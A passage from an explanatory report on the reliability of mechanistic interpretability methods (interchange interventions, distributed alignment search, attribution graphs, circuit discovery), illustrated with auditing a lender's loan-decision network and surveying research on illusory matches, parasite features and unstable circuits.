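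The auditor also needs access to the network's internal activity, because interchange interventions involve reading a layer's activity and overwriting it during a run. DAS also needs gradients from the later layers to train the rotation, which had 16.8 million adjustable numbers for Alpaca. A service that only accepts an application and returns a decision allows none of this, so the lender would have to hand over the weights or run the tests under supervision.

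Finally, the auditor needs suitable pairs of inputs, with the value of each variable known for both. Random pairs are often uninformative. If neither applicant can afford the loan, copying "affordable" from one to the other should change nothing, so the test will usually pass whichever part of the network the auditor swaps. For loans, a program can calculate affordability and pick pairs for which rival explanations predict different outputs. In medicine, the variable might be whether a scan shows fluid around the lungs. A doctor would have to label the scans before the auditor could choose pairs, and a labeling mistake would look like a failure of the small model.

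## Whether passing the intervention test identifies the mechanism

Suppose a small causal model of a lender's policy passes every interchange intervention, for an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00. An auditor can conclude that the model describes how the policy decides only if the mechanism is identifiable, meaning that only one explanation of it fits the evidence. Sometimes several different models pass, and the test can't distinguish between them. At other times the model that passes describes something the network doesn't do, which is worse for an audit because it could lead a regulator to wrongly accuse or clear a lender.

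### Counting the models that pass

One example is a network that approves applicants who can afford the loan, have a clean record and have a steady job. Each of its three hidden units stores whether one of these conditions is met, as 0 or 1, and its output unit adds the three values and approves if the total is 3. There are eight kinds of applicant, and so 64 pairs of base and source.

One small model first combines affordability and the clean record into a variable called "sound", then approves sound applicants who have a steady job. If the auditor swaps "sound" by copying the first two hidden units together, the network matches the model in all 64 cases. The two models that combine a different pair first do equally well, as do the three models whose only internal variable is one of the answers and the model with one variable for all three answers together. All seven models have an IIA of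 1.00. With ten answers instead of three, there would be 1,023 such models.

The network never computes the judgement "sound", because it adds all three numbers in one step. The check that Geiger and colleagues used on their equality task would show this, since the two copied units still hold the two answers separately. The check rules out the four models that combine answers. The other three are compatible with each other because each describes a different unit.

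Larger networks leave more room for ambiguity. Several parts of a network may each reproduce the same behaviour, one part may have several interpretations, and one algorithm may align with several places in the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) cite a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) showing that many algorithms can also align with a single network.

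An auditor can tolerate some ambiguity about the mechanism. Whether the lender's network adds three answers in one step or two makes no difference to applicants. The ambiguity becomes serious when the models that pass the test differ on which facts the lender uses, or in their predictions for applicants nobody has tested.

### Two inputs that always agree

Jørgensen's *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a tiny counterexample to the formal definition of abstraction, including the version by Geiger and colleagues. A system has two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂. X₁ sets an intermediate variable, X₃, which sets the output. X₂ has no effect on the output. Jørgensen allows only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X₁ and X₂ are always equal.

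The small model is a chain in which Y₁ sets Y₂ and Y₂ sets Y₃. Jørgensen lets Y₁ stand for X₂, the irrelevant input, Y₂ for X₃, and Y₃ for the output. The two systems then agree on every allowed input, even when someone sets the intermediate variable by hand. The small model therefore meets the definition even though the wrong input causes its output. The mistake appears only on an input such as (1, 0), where the small model predicts 0 and the real system returns 1.

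Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applicants from two districts. Everyone from North earns at least 40,000, and everyone from South earns less. The lender's network uses only the district, which it stores in one hidden unit. An auditor proposes that the network approves anyone who earns at least 40,000, and aligns this income condition with that unit. All one million pairs of past applicants pass the swap test. The auditor would then report that the network decides by income, although it decides by district.

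One could object that the small model is a valid abstraction as long as the two inputs are always equal. Jørgensen replies that the purpose of looking inside a network is to learn how it computes its output and use that to predict its behaviour on new inputs. A model that identifies the wrong cause can't do that. A commenter on the post suggests attaching an explicit condition to the model, in this case "X₁ = X₂". Jørgensen agrees that the condition would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the model a good explanation of the mechanism.

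Such a condition is still useful in an audit because it shows the regulator which cases to try next. If the condition on the lender's model is "district and income agree", the obvious test is an application from South with an income of 50,000. But somebody has to notice the condition first, and a real loan file contains many coincidences that nobody has listed. Another commenter argues that for any finite set of inputs on which a model is valid, one can construct a network that behaves the same way on those inputs and differently on a new one. Passing the test on past applicants therefore guarantees nothing about the next applicant without a further assumption about the kind of network.

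### Any algorithm can fit any network

Jørgensen's example depends on two inputs coinciding, but the alignment map creates a much more general problem. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks only for straight directions. The definition of abstraction doesn't require the map to be restricted this way, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts in more complicated ways.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The theorem covers swaps of values that come from runs on real inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally use. It has five assumptions:

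- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activity at every layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs already agree with the algorithm's.

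An absurd model of a loan policy shows how a map can achieve this. Suppose the network ignores surnames, but its hidden layers still carry the whole application. The model has a variable for which half of the alphabet the applicant's surname falls in. It makes the usual decision if this variable agrees with the surname on the form, and reverses the decision if it doesn't. On ordinary applications the variable always agrees with the surname, so the model matches the network.

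When the variable from Zhou's run is copied into a run on Adams, who qualifies for a loan, the causal model predicts a refusal. An unrestricted map can encode each applicant's activity as a pair: the surname's half of the alphabet, and everything else about the applicant. After the swap, the pair consists of "second half" and everything else about Adams, including her surname. No real applicant has that pair, so the map can decode it into whatever activity leads to a refusal. The same method works for every other pair of applicants. The network passes the test although surnames play no part in its decisions, because the map contains all the information needed to produce the predicted answers.

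Most of the assumptions are easy to meet. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if the arithmetic is exact. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, because some networks may be unable to produce certain outputs, but they consider this rare in practice.

Because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, the researchers trained flexible non-linear maps, first on the equality task that Geiger and colleagues had used to develop DAS. The scores for the two comparisons fell in the third layer with rotations, as in the original study, but were close to perfect in every layer with the non-linear map, so they no longer indicated where the network handled the comparisons. Even a network with random weights, which can't do the task, reached an IIA of more than 80%. The model based on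 the first object's identity stayed near 50% with every map. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained, since the network does seem to carry the information.

They then turned to Pythia, a family of small language models, and a task called indirect object identification. The model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. For example, after "Anna and Ben were at the market. Ben gave the mango to", the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names.

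With the non-linear map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. The largest began learning it around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect score at every stage, including before training began. These results suggest that the theorem's assumption that the network can solve the task isn't always necessary.

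Allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones, removes the most extreme false matches. With a linear map, the score on the largest model roughly followed the model's own ability and approached 100% only at the end of training. But this restriction creates what Sutter, Minder and colleagues call a dilemma. A researcher who insists on linear maps may miss a variable that the network uses, while one who allows complex maps may find a variable that isn't there. The results can't show which kind of map is right, because each analysis assumes an answer from the start. The researchers lean towards linear maps here but say they can't formally justify that choice. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

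A second remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the non-linear map failed, with low IIA. An auditor should therefore check that the test applicants differ from the training applicants in the ways that matter. A random split of one file is too weak, since the maps for random networks also passed on unseen test data in the main experiments. Testing with new names can expose a map that has memorised the old ones, but it can't expose a map that exploits some stable feature of the network's activity, and such features are available even to linear maps.

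### A swap that opens an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a swap along a direction can succeed without acting on the path that the network uses. They combine two directions in the network's activity. The first, called disconnected, differs between the two inputs, but later layers do not use it. The second, called dormant, has the same value for both inputs, but changing it would change the output.

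Their toy example is a network that copies a number, x, from input to output. It has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 1 is disconnected, unit 2 is dormant, and unit 3 carries the signal. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies activity from a run on 5. If the copied part represents x, the output should change from 1 to 5. The table shows what happens for two choices of what to copy:

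| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no swap | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 with unit 3 from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 with the diagonal of units 1 and 2 from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps give the right answer. In the last row, the researcher copies the position along the line halfway between the axes of units 1 and 2. That position differs between the runs only because unit 1 differs. But moving along the line changes both units, so unit 2 rises to 2, a value that it never has in an ordinary run. In general, if d is the position along the disconnected direction, the new activity is

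base activity + ½ (d_source − d_base) × (disconnected direction + dormant direction)

The disconnected direction provides the difference, and the dormant one affects the output. A search that adjusts its direction until swaps succeed, as DAS does, can end up combining the two.

Makelov and colleagues expect these combinations to be common in the MLP layers of transformers. An MLP layer expands the activity into many hidden units and then compresses it. The compression discards many directions, so many are disconnected. In GPT-2 small, they used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names in the indirect object task, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. For comparison, they found a direction in the main stream of activity between layers and confirmed its role with further experiments on how the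 network used it. They argue that the main stream is less prone to the problem.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" shows that swapping a language model's activations along one direction can change which fact it recalls, such as the city in which a landmark stands, even when the model doesn't normally use that direction to recall the fact. Such a swap is approximately equivalent to a small edit of the network's weights. This may explain why researchers could change a fact by editing weights that didn't appear to store it. A lender that corrects a biased decision by editing one layer therefore hasn't proved that the bias was in that layer.

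### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the disconnected part of a direction and repeating the swap. If most of the effect disappears, they conclude that the original direction was illusory. Wu, Geiger and colleagues apply this test to unit 3 of the toy network, the unit everyone agrees is the right answer.

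Unit 3 has a disconnected part too. Raising unit 3 by 0.8 while lowering unit 2 by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged, because unit 2 has twice the weight. Without that part, the direction shrinks to 0.4 on unit 2 and 0.2 on unit 3, and the swap produces an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This test therefore classifies unit 3 as an illusion, even though unit 3 carries the signal. The diagonal does slightly better, with an output of 2.6.

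The calculation depends on whether the shortened direction is rescaled. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, but they say that the original code rescales it to a length of one, and they expect this to make the apparent illusion larger. In the toy network, rescaling removes the effect entirely, because the hidden units become 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and the output is 5. The diagonal gives the same result. The test therefore fails to single out unit 3 with or without rescaling.

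Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. The directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP layers had an IIA of between 0% and 4.2%, compared with about 70% for the direction in the main stream. The network's accuracy on the task was 91.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search in the MLP layers failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had used a different measure, which is how far a swap narrows the gap between the scores of the two names. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, that measure shows an effect of about 50%, although the network's answer stays the same.

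Another weakness of the experiments on facts is that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. The small model in that case contains only the claim that the network returns the source's answer, which doesn't explain how the network recalls the fact. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

The reply considerably weakens the evidence that a high IIA in GPT-2 came from an unused path, but it doesn't make the two directions in the toy network equivalent. Wu and colleagues accept that such cases will be common, but they regard them as facts about how the network represents information. In their view, the toy network has more than one valid abstraction, much as x − x + x copies x in two ways. An auditor could use either direction to control the output, but to learn which path the lender's network uses for ordinary applicants,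 the auditor needs unit 3, which the swap test alone can't single out.

### Activity that no input produces

In the toy case, unit 2 reveals the false explanation because its value is always 0 in ordinary runs. But rejecting every swap that leads to unnatural activity is not a reliable way to catch false explanations, because it would also reject the correct swap. Copying unit 3 gives the values 1, 0 and 5, a combination that no input produces.

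Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping values between samples of a network's activity almost unavoidably produces activity outside the natural range. For example, if the natural activity of two units fills a circle of radius 1 around zero, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. With enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. The researchers also measured activity after three common kinds of intervention, including Boundless DAS, the method Wu and colleagues had applied to Alpaca. In each case, the resulting activity was further from the natural activity than two natural samples were from each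 other.

Some of these departures are harmless. If later layers ignore the unnatural part, it can't affect the output, although it could still mislead someone who makes a claim about the steps in between. Others switch on parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. There are two natural examples of each class. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to the activity of each class B example, to turn it into class A:

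| Activity | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example of A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second example of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either example of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First example of B, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second example of B, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds in both examples, but in the first it works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the final class would count that success as evidence about how the network recognises class A.

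An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an extra value that depends on the context. After the same intervention, the network still answers A when the context value is below 0.75, but switches to C above that. In ordinary use, it would never answer C at a context value below 1. A test that used only context values below 0.75 would miss this side effect. Checking every context is impossible, so the researchers recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the network's activity from its natural range and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

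They also propose a partial remedy. While training the alignment map, they add a penalty that pulls the activity after each swap towards the average of natural examples with the same values of the variables. If "affordable" were swapped into a run on an applicant with a clean record, the penalty would pull the activity towards the average for real applicants who can afford the loan and have a clean record. On the price task Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca, a small penalty reduced the departure from natural activity without lowering IIA. On artificial data with ten classes, a version of the penalty used alone cut the departure from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. The resulting maps also worked better on classes outside the training set.

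The penalty makes a swap less likely to rely on a silent path but doesn't guarantee that it won't. It treats harmless and harmful departures alike, and the researchers have no general method for telling them apart. It also needs natural examples of every combination of values, and the lender's file has no low earners from North whose activity could serve as a target.

### Parasite features

A false match can also arise without a silent path or a complicated map. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) again combine two directions. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. Moving the activity along a steering direction changes the output in a particular way. Both can be part of the network's normal computation, but if the network doesn't use the first to control the second, a map that connects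 them picks out a parasite feature.

The paper begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. An added unit records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. A map can read the gender from this unit and write the result onto the direction that controls the verb. With this map, swapping the subject's gender changes the verb from "is" to "are", although gender has no influence on the verb in this model.

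Linear maps make this possible because they can read along one direction and write along another. Swapping one coordinate of a linear map has the effect

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

Here r is the reading direction, w is the writing direction, and the bracket measures how far apart the two inputs are along r. In a parasite, r is the discriminative direction. If the discriminative and steering directions are at right angles, w is the discriminative direction plus λ times the steering direction, and λ controls how strongly the swap pushes the output.

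The push must be strong enough to change the output when the two inputs differ in the property, but weak enough to leave it unchanged when they don't. Suppose one group lies above +1 on the discriminative direction and the other below −1, with a spread of at most 0.5 within each group. On the steering direction, all natural activity lies at +2 or −2, and the output is always of one kind above +1 and of the other below −1.

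- **Different groups.** The inputs are more than 2 apart, so the push is more than 2λ. It has to carry activity from −2 past +1, a distance of 3, which requires λ to be at least 1.5.
- **Same group.** The inputs are at most 0.5 apart, so the push is at most 0.5λ. It must not carry activity from 2 down to 1, which requires λ to be less than 2.

Any λ between 1.5 and 2 works. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever there is such a gap between the two limits and the two directions don't lie along the same line. The theorem doesn't require the directions to be related in the network.

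Restricting the map to rotations makes parasites harder to create but doesn't rule them out. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, and it can't amplify the push. In the example, the groups would have to lie beyond +3 and −3 on the discriminative direction instead of +1 and −1. The network would have to encode the unused property more strongly than the variable that controls the output, and activity within each group would have to vary little. A second theorem shows that a parasite is possible under those conditions.

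### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

The researchers tried to create the gender parasite in real language models. Every sentence had a singular subject, and the target verb was "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". No competent model of English follows this rule. They used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates, which is barely more flexible than ordinary DAS. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, interventions using this map strongly controlled the verb, including on sentences outside the training set.

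They repeated the experiment on two other models. The score is a logarithm of the change in odds, so a score of 2.5 means that the swap multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 12. The table gives the best score in any layer:

| Model | Rotation only | Rotation with linear adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

On GPT-2 Medium, the plain rotation did as well as the more flexible map. On Pythia, the flexible map scored 4.3 for a genuine rule, that the subject's number controls the verb. The parasites are weaker than that, but a researcher without the genuine rule for comparison could easily mistake them for a real finding.

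Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. The second task is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. An earlier benchmark proposed that language models might also have a variable for the carried one. If Llama 3.1 8B works this way, copying the variable from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable. The slightly more flexible map found one that controlled the answer on held-out sums, and several checks suggest that it was a parasite:

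- **Geometry.** The researchers moved the activity to points all over the map's two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For the genuine rule about subjects and verbs, the two directions lined up.
- **Removal.** Llama answers 99.1% of the sums correctly. When the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found, accuracy was 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions gave an average of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 percentage points over ten trials.
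- **Other amounts.** They trained the map to make the same swap change the answer by 1 instead of 10, then by 2, and so on up to 9. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount.

The last check is the most convincing, because carrying doesn't involve adding 3 or 7 to the total. If the map can make it do so, the map's success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama carries ones in this way. The 0.3-point drop in the removal test is small, but it is more than twice the variation between random removals, so the two dimensions may contribute something. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that finding a parasite doesn't rule out the proposed variable, because Llama might represent it in a form that these maps can't capture.

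Testing on new inputs doesn't catch every parasite. In another experiment, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment meaning positive and food meaning negative. On test sentences that shared no topic nouns or sentiment adjectives with the training sentences, swapping the topic made the target answer 37 times more likely relative to the alternative. This map worked on new words because it relied on a real distinction between food and entertainment, whereas the non-linear map on Pythia had memorised names and failed on unseen ones.

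A check for unnatural activity would not necessarily detect a parasite either. A steering direction can be active in ordinary use, so the swap may leave the network in a state it often reaches from other inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the earlier cases, which depend on a dormant direction, as a special case of parasites.

A lender's network might infer an applicant's sex from her first name but never use it. If the network's activity also has a direction that controls approval, a linear map might connect the two. Swapping "sex" would then change the odds of approval, and an auditor could wrongly accuse the lender of discrimination. Changing the first name on the form and running the policy again would be a better test, because it shows whether the information affects the decision through the network's own computation. That test works for properties an auditor can edit on the form,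 but it can't settle whether the network has an internal variable such as "affordable", because any change to income or debt that alters affordability would also alter whatever else the network computes from them.

### Checking that the network needs the variable

Swaps show that a variable is sufficient to change the output. The carry-one task shows why an auditor should also remove the variable to test whether it is necessary. If a lender's network makes the same decisions after the auditor removes "affordable", the auditor has good reason to doubt that the network relied on it.

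A proposed mechanism can be real even if it fails an intervention test, because other parts of the network may take over when one is removed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) shows that tests of this kind systematically overlook causes when each is enough to produce the effect on its own. Suppose a lender's network has two separate paths that each refuse anyone with a past default. Removing either path changes no decisions, since the other still refuses the same people. An auditor who tested the paths one at a time would conclude that the network doesn't use past defaults. Removing both would reveal that it does, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. With 20 candidate parts there are 190 pairs, and with 100 there are 4,950, before counting larger groups.

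The same paper warns against combining the results of separate tests, because one part of a neural network can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third. Suppose an applicant's income only moves a hidden score between 10 and 30, and the decision changes when the score reaches 50. Separate tests could show that income changes the score and that changing the score can change the decision, but an auditor who then drew an arrow from income through the score to the decision would be wrong. The auditor has to test the whole path from income to decision, using the values that real applicants produce.

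## How often extraction fails

No single number describes how often extraction fails, because researchers count different things. One method might give an auditor a readable model for only 25 of 100 loan applications, yet predict nearly every swap correctly for those 25. Another might produce a model every time, but a different one on each run. Five rates are worth keeping apart:

- how often a method produces no model that a person can use
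- how often the network and the model respond differently to an intervention
- how often a model that fits one set of inputs fails on another
- how much the model changes when someone reruns the method on new data or with new settings
- how far the model departs from a mechanism that researchers planted in the network themselves

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes four causes of failure: noisy estimates, models too simple for the network, incompatible models that fit equally well, and measurements that don't match the claim, as when someone concludes that a network uses a concept because a probe can detect it. Collecting more data helps mainly with noisy estimates.

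### Prompts that yield no explanation

The best-known figure for usable explanations comes from the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They call the share difficult to quantify precisely, and it rests on their own judgement of what is satisfying. Their method builds an "attribution graph" for one prompt at a time:

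1. Researchers train a replacement for the network's MLP layers. For Haiku it has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once, and many respond to a concept that a person can name.
2. They run the prompt and add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original.
3. A program draws weighted arrows to show how much each active feature, input word and error term contributes to later features and to the output.
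4. The researchers prune the weak parts, group similar features, and test the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original network.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Extraction succeeded here, but the published cases are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

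In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured how much such graphs leave out, using an 18-layer test model. Without the error terms, the replacement model chose the same next token as the network on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy prompts, they tested only those that the network got right with less than 80% confidence. In one sample graph, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input words. The rest came from error terms, which nobody can interpret.

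Pruning a graph until it is small enough to read reduces how much it explains. The table shows this effect for a prompt about an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from parts still in the graph, not from error terms or pruned nodes.

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The method also doesn't explain the network's attention, which determines which earlier words the network draws on at each point. Sometimes the important part of the computation happens there. In one test, Claude was asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, and correctly answered B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text following the label "(b)", but it didn't show how the network had worked out that this option was correct. Ameisen and colleagues found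 many cases in which this gap made the graphs essentially useless.

Reading a graph takes an experienced researcher one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. At one hour per graph, explaining 5,000 loan refusals would take one person nearly three working years. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily miss one.

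### Interventions that don't have the predicted effect

Attribution graphs describe the replacement model, so the original network may respond differently to an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues changed matching features in both. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

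Agreement can be far lower. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carried 1 in Olmo-3-7B as it added numbers. Olmo-3-7B is an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of its later training. Dalton paired four-digit sums so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, nothing carries into the tens column in 2314 + 1423 = 3737. If the network adds column by column, copying a carry into that column from another sum should change the answer to 3747.

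Earlier researchers had applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca. Dalton trained the method on 1,024 pairs, chose the best version using another 256, and tested that version on 64 new pairs. The early version of Olmo had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, while the final version had also gone through reinforcement learning.

| Result on the 64 new pairs | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
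| Exactly the predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

In the early version, the swap succeeded once and disturbed other digits in more than a third of cases. In the final version, it succeeded eight times, or in 12.5% of cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 23%. A simpler swap, which copied all the activity at one layer for the eight tokens before the calculation, never produced the predicted answer.

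Probes at the end of the prompt could still partly detect the carry, with an accuracy of 71% to 74%, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. An auditor who relied on probes might have reported that Olmo uses a carry variable. Dalton's results don't rule out such a variable, since the network may spread it over many tokens. Olmo also writes out its working, so it may take some carries from its own text. For an audit, a clear failure like Dalton's is safer than an apparent success like the one in Llama, where a slightly more flexible map seemed to control the carry but had probably found a parasite feature.

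Scores from separate studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own tasks and tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives every method the same input pairs and keeps part of the test data private. Its tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. DAS was the best method for locating variables. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way to split a network's activity into readable features without specifying those features in advance, did no better than the network's raw units. These results rank the methods but don't establish what score an audit would require.

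*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on a competition that used the benchmark, says that combining several methods worked well for finding circuits. The report also describes substantial improvements from non-linear methods for locating variables, but these are less reassuring than they seem because non-linear maps can also score highly on networks with random weights.

### Circuits that fail on similar inputs

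To test a circuit, researchers usually hold the rest of the network at the values it takes on a contrasting input. They then measure how strongly the output favours the right answer over the contrasting one. If m is that measure, C the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the network with every part held fixed, the score is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If the network scores 4, the fixed network −4 and the circuit 2, the result is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. Researchers call this ratio faithfulness, but "recovery" is a less misleading name because it measures only how much of the network's behaviour the circuit recovers.

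In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and used three language models. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. They counted a transfer as a failure only if recovery fell by more than random variation would explain.

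In 43 of 136 pairs of variants (32%), each variant's circuit worked on the other. In another 86 (63%), only one of the two circuits did, and in seven (5%) neither did. A circuit could recover much less of the behaviour on another variant. One task lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 0.93 of the behaviour on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, though a person would call both the same task.

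Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a similar effect from sentence templates. They identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts that tested subject-verb agreement. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none between groups. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, the researchers doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. They also tested sparse networks, which are trained to have few connections so that they are easier to interpret, but found no strong evidence that sparsity solves the problem.

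### Different circuits from the same network

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search for them. It compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 20 connections each, 12 of them shared, have an index of 12/28, or 0.43.

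The study used GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters, on three simple language tasks. In one test, called bootstrapping, it drew 100 datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and used each dataset to search for a circuit. The other tests used newly generated examples or paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the network's.

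| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Random redraw of the same examples | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Newly generated examples | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 under bootstrapping as the minimum for a stable circuit, and the average circuit here is well below that. The paraphrasing result seems to conflict with the nearly separate circuits that Wu, Tonin and Cevher found for different templates. But Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, not those for individual prompts, and they didn't paraphrase the verb task.

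Changing the settings had an even larger effect. On a task about choosing a later year, six of seven configurations produced circuits for Llama with almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but the Jaccard index between these circuits and the most typical one was as low as 0.09. An auditor who tried only one configuration would not have known that another would give an almost entirely different diagram with similar accuracy.

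Part of the instability comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often close to half its average. With the usual fast approximation, the standard deviation was larger and often exceeded the average. They caution that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because better estimates might reduce the variation.

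Wu, Tonin and Cevher have since shown that some of the noise is avoidable. The standard method moves gradually from one input to another, averages the gradient (the output's sensitivity to a connection) over that path, and multiplies the average by the total change in the connection's activity. Their method instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activity at that step, then adds the results. Suppose the activity rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 4, and stays at 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The standard method gives 2 × 1 = 2, while the new method gives 4 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4, which is the real effect. In their experiments, the new method's circuits were at least as stable under resampling as the standard method's, and often more stable.

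They also argue that the extremely poor scores circuits sometimes get on individual inputs are largely harmless. The recovery score is a ratio, so it can be very large when the network's own response is tiny. If the network's response is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.10, recovery is 5, even though the two differ by only 0.08. A regulator who set a limit on the worst score could reject a circuit for this reason alone.

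An unstable diagram can still be useful for controlling a network. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes two searches, on different samples of examples, for circuits behind toxic and sycophantic text in Gemma-2-2B. The Jaccard index between the circuits from the two searches was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. But the researchers derived very similar adjustments to the network's activity from both searches, and these reduced the unwanted behaviour by almost the same amount. This would satisfy a developer who wanted less toxic text, but not a loan applicant who asked which path through the lender's network led to her refusal.

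### Networks with a known mechanism

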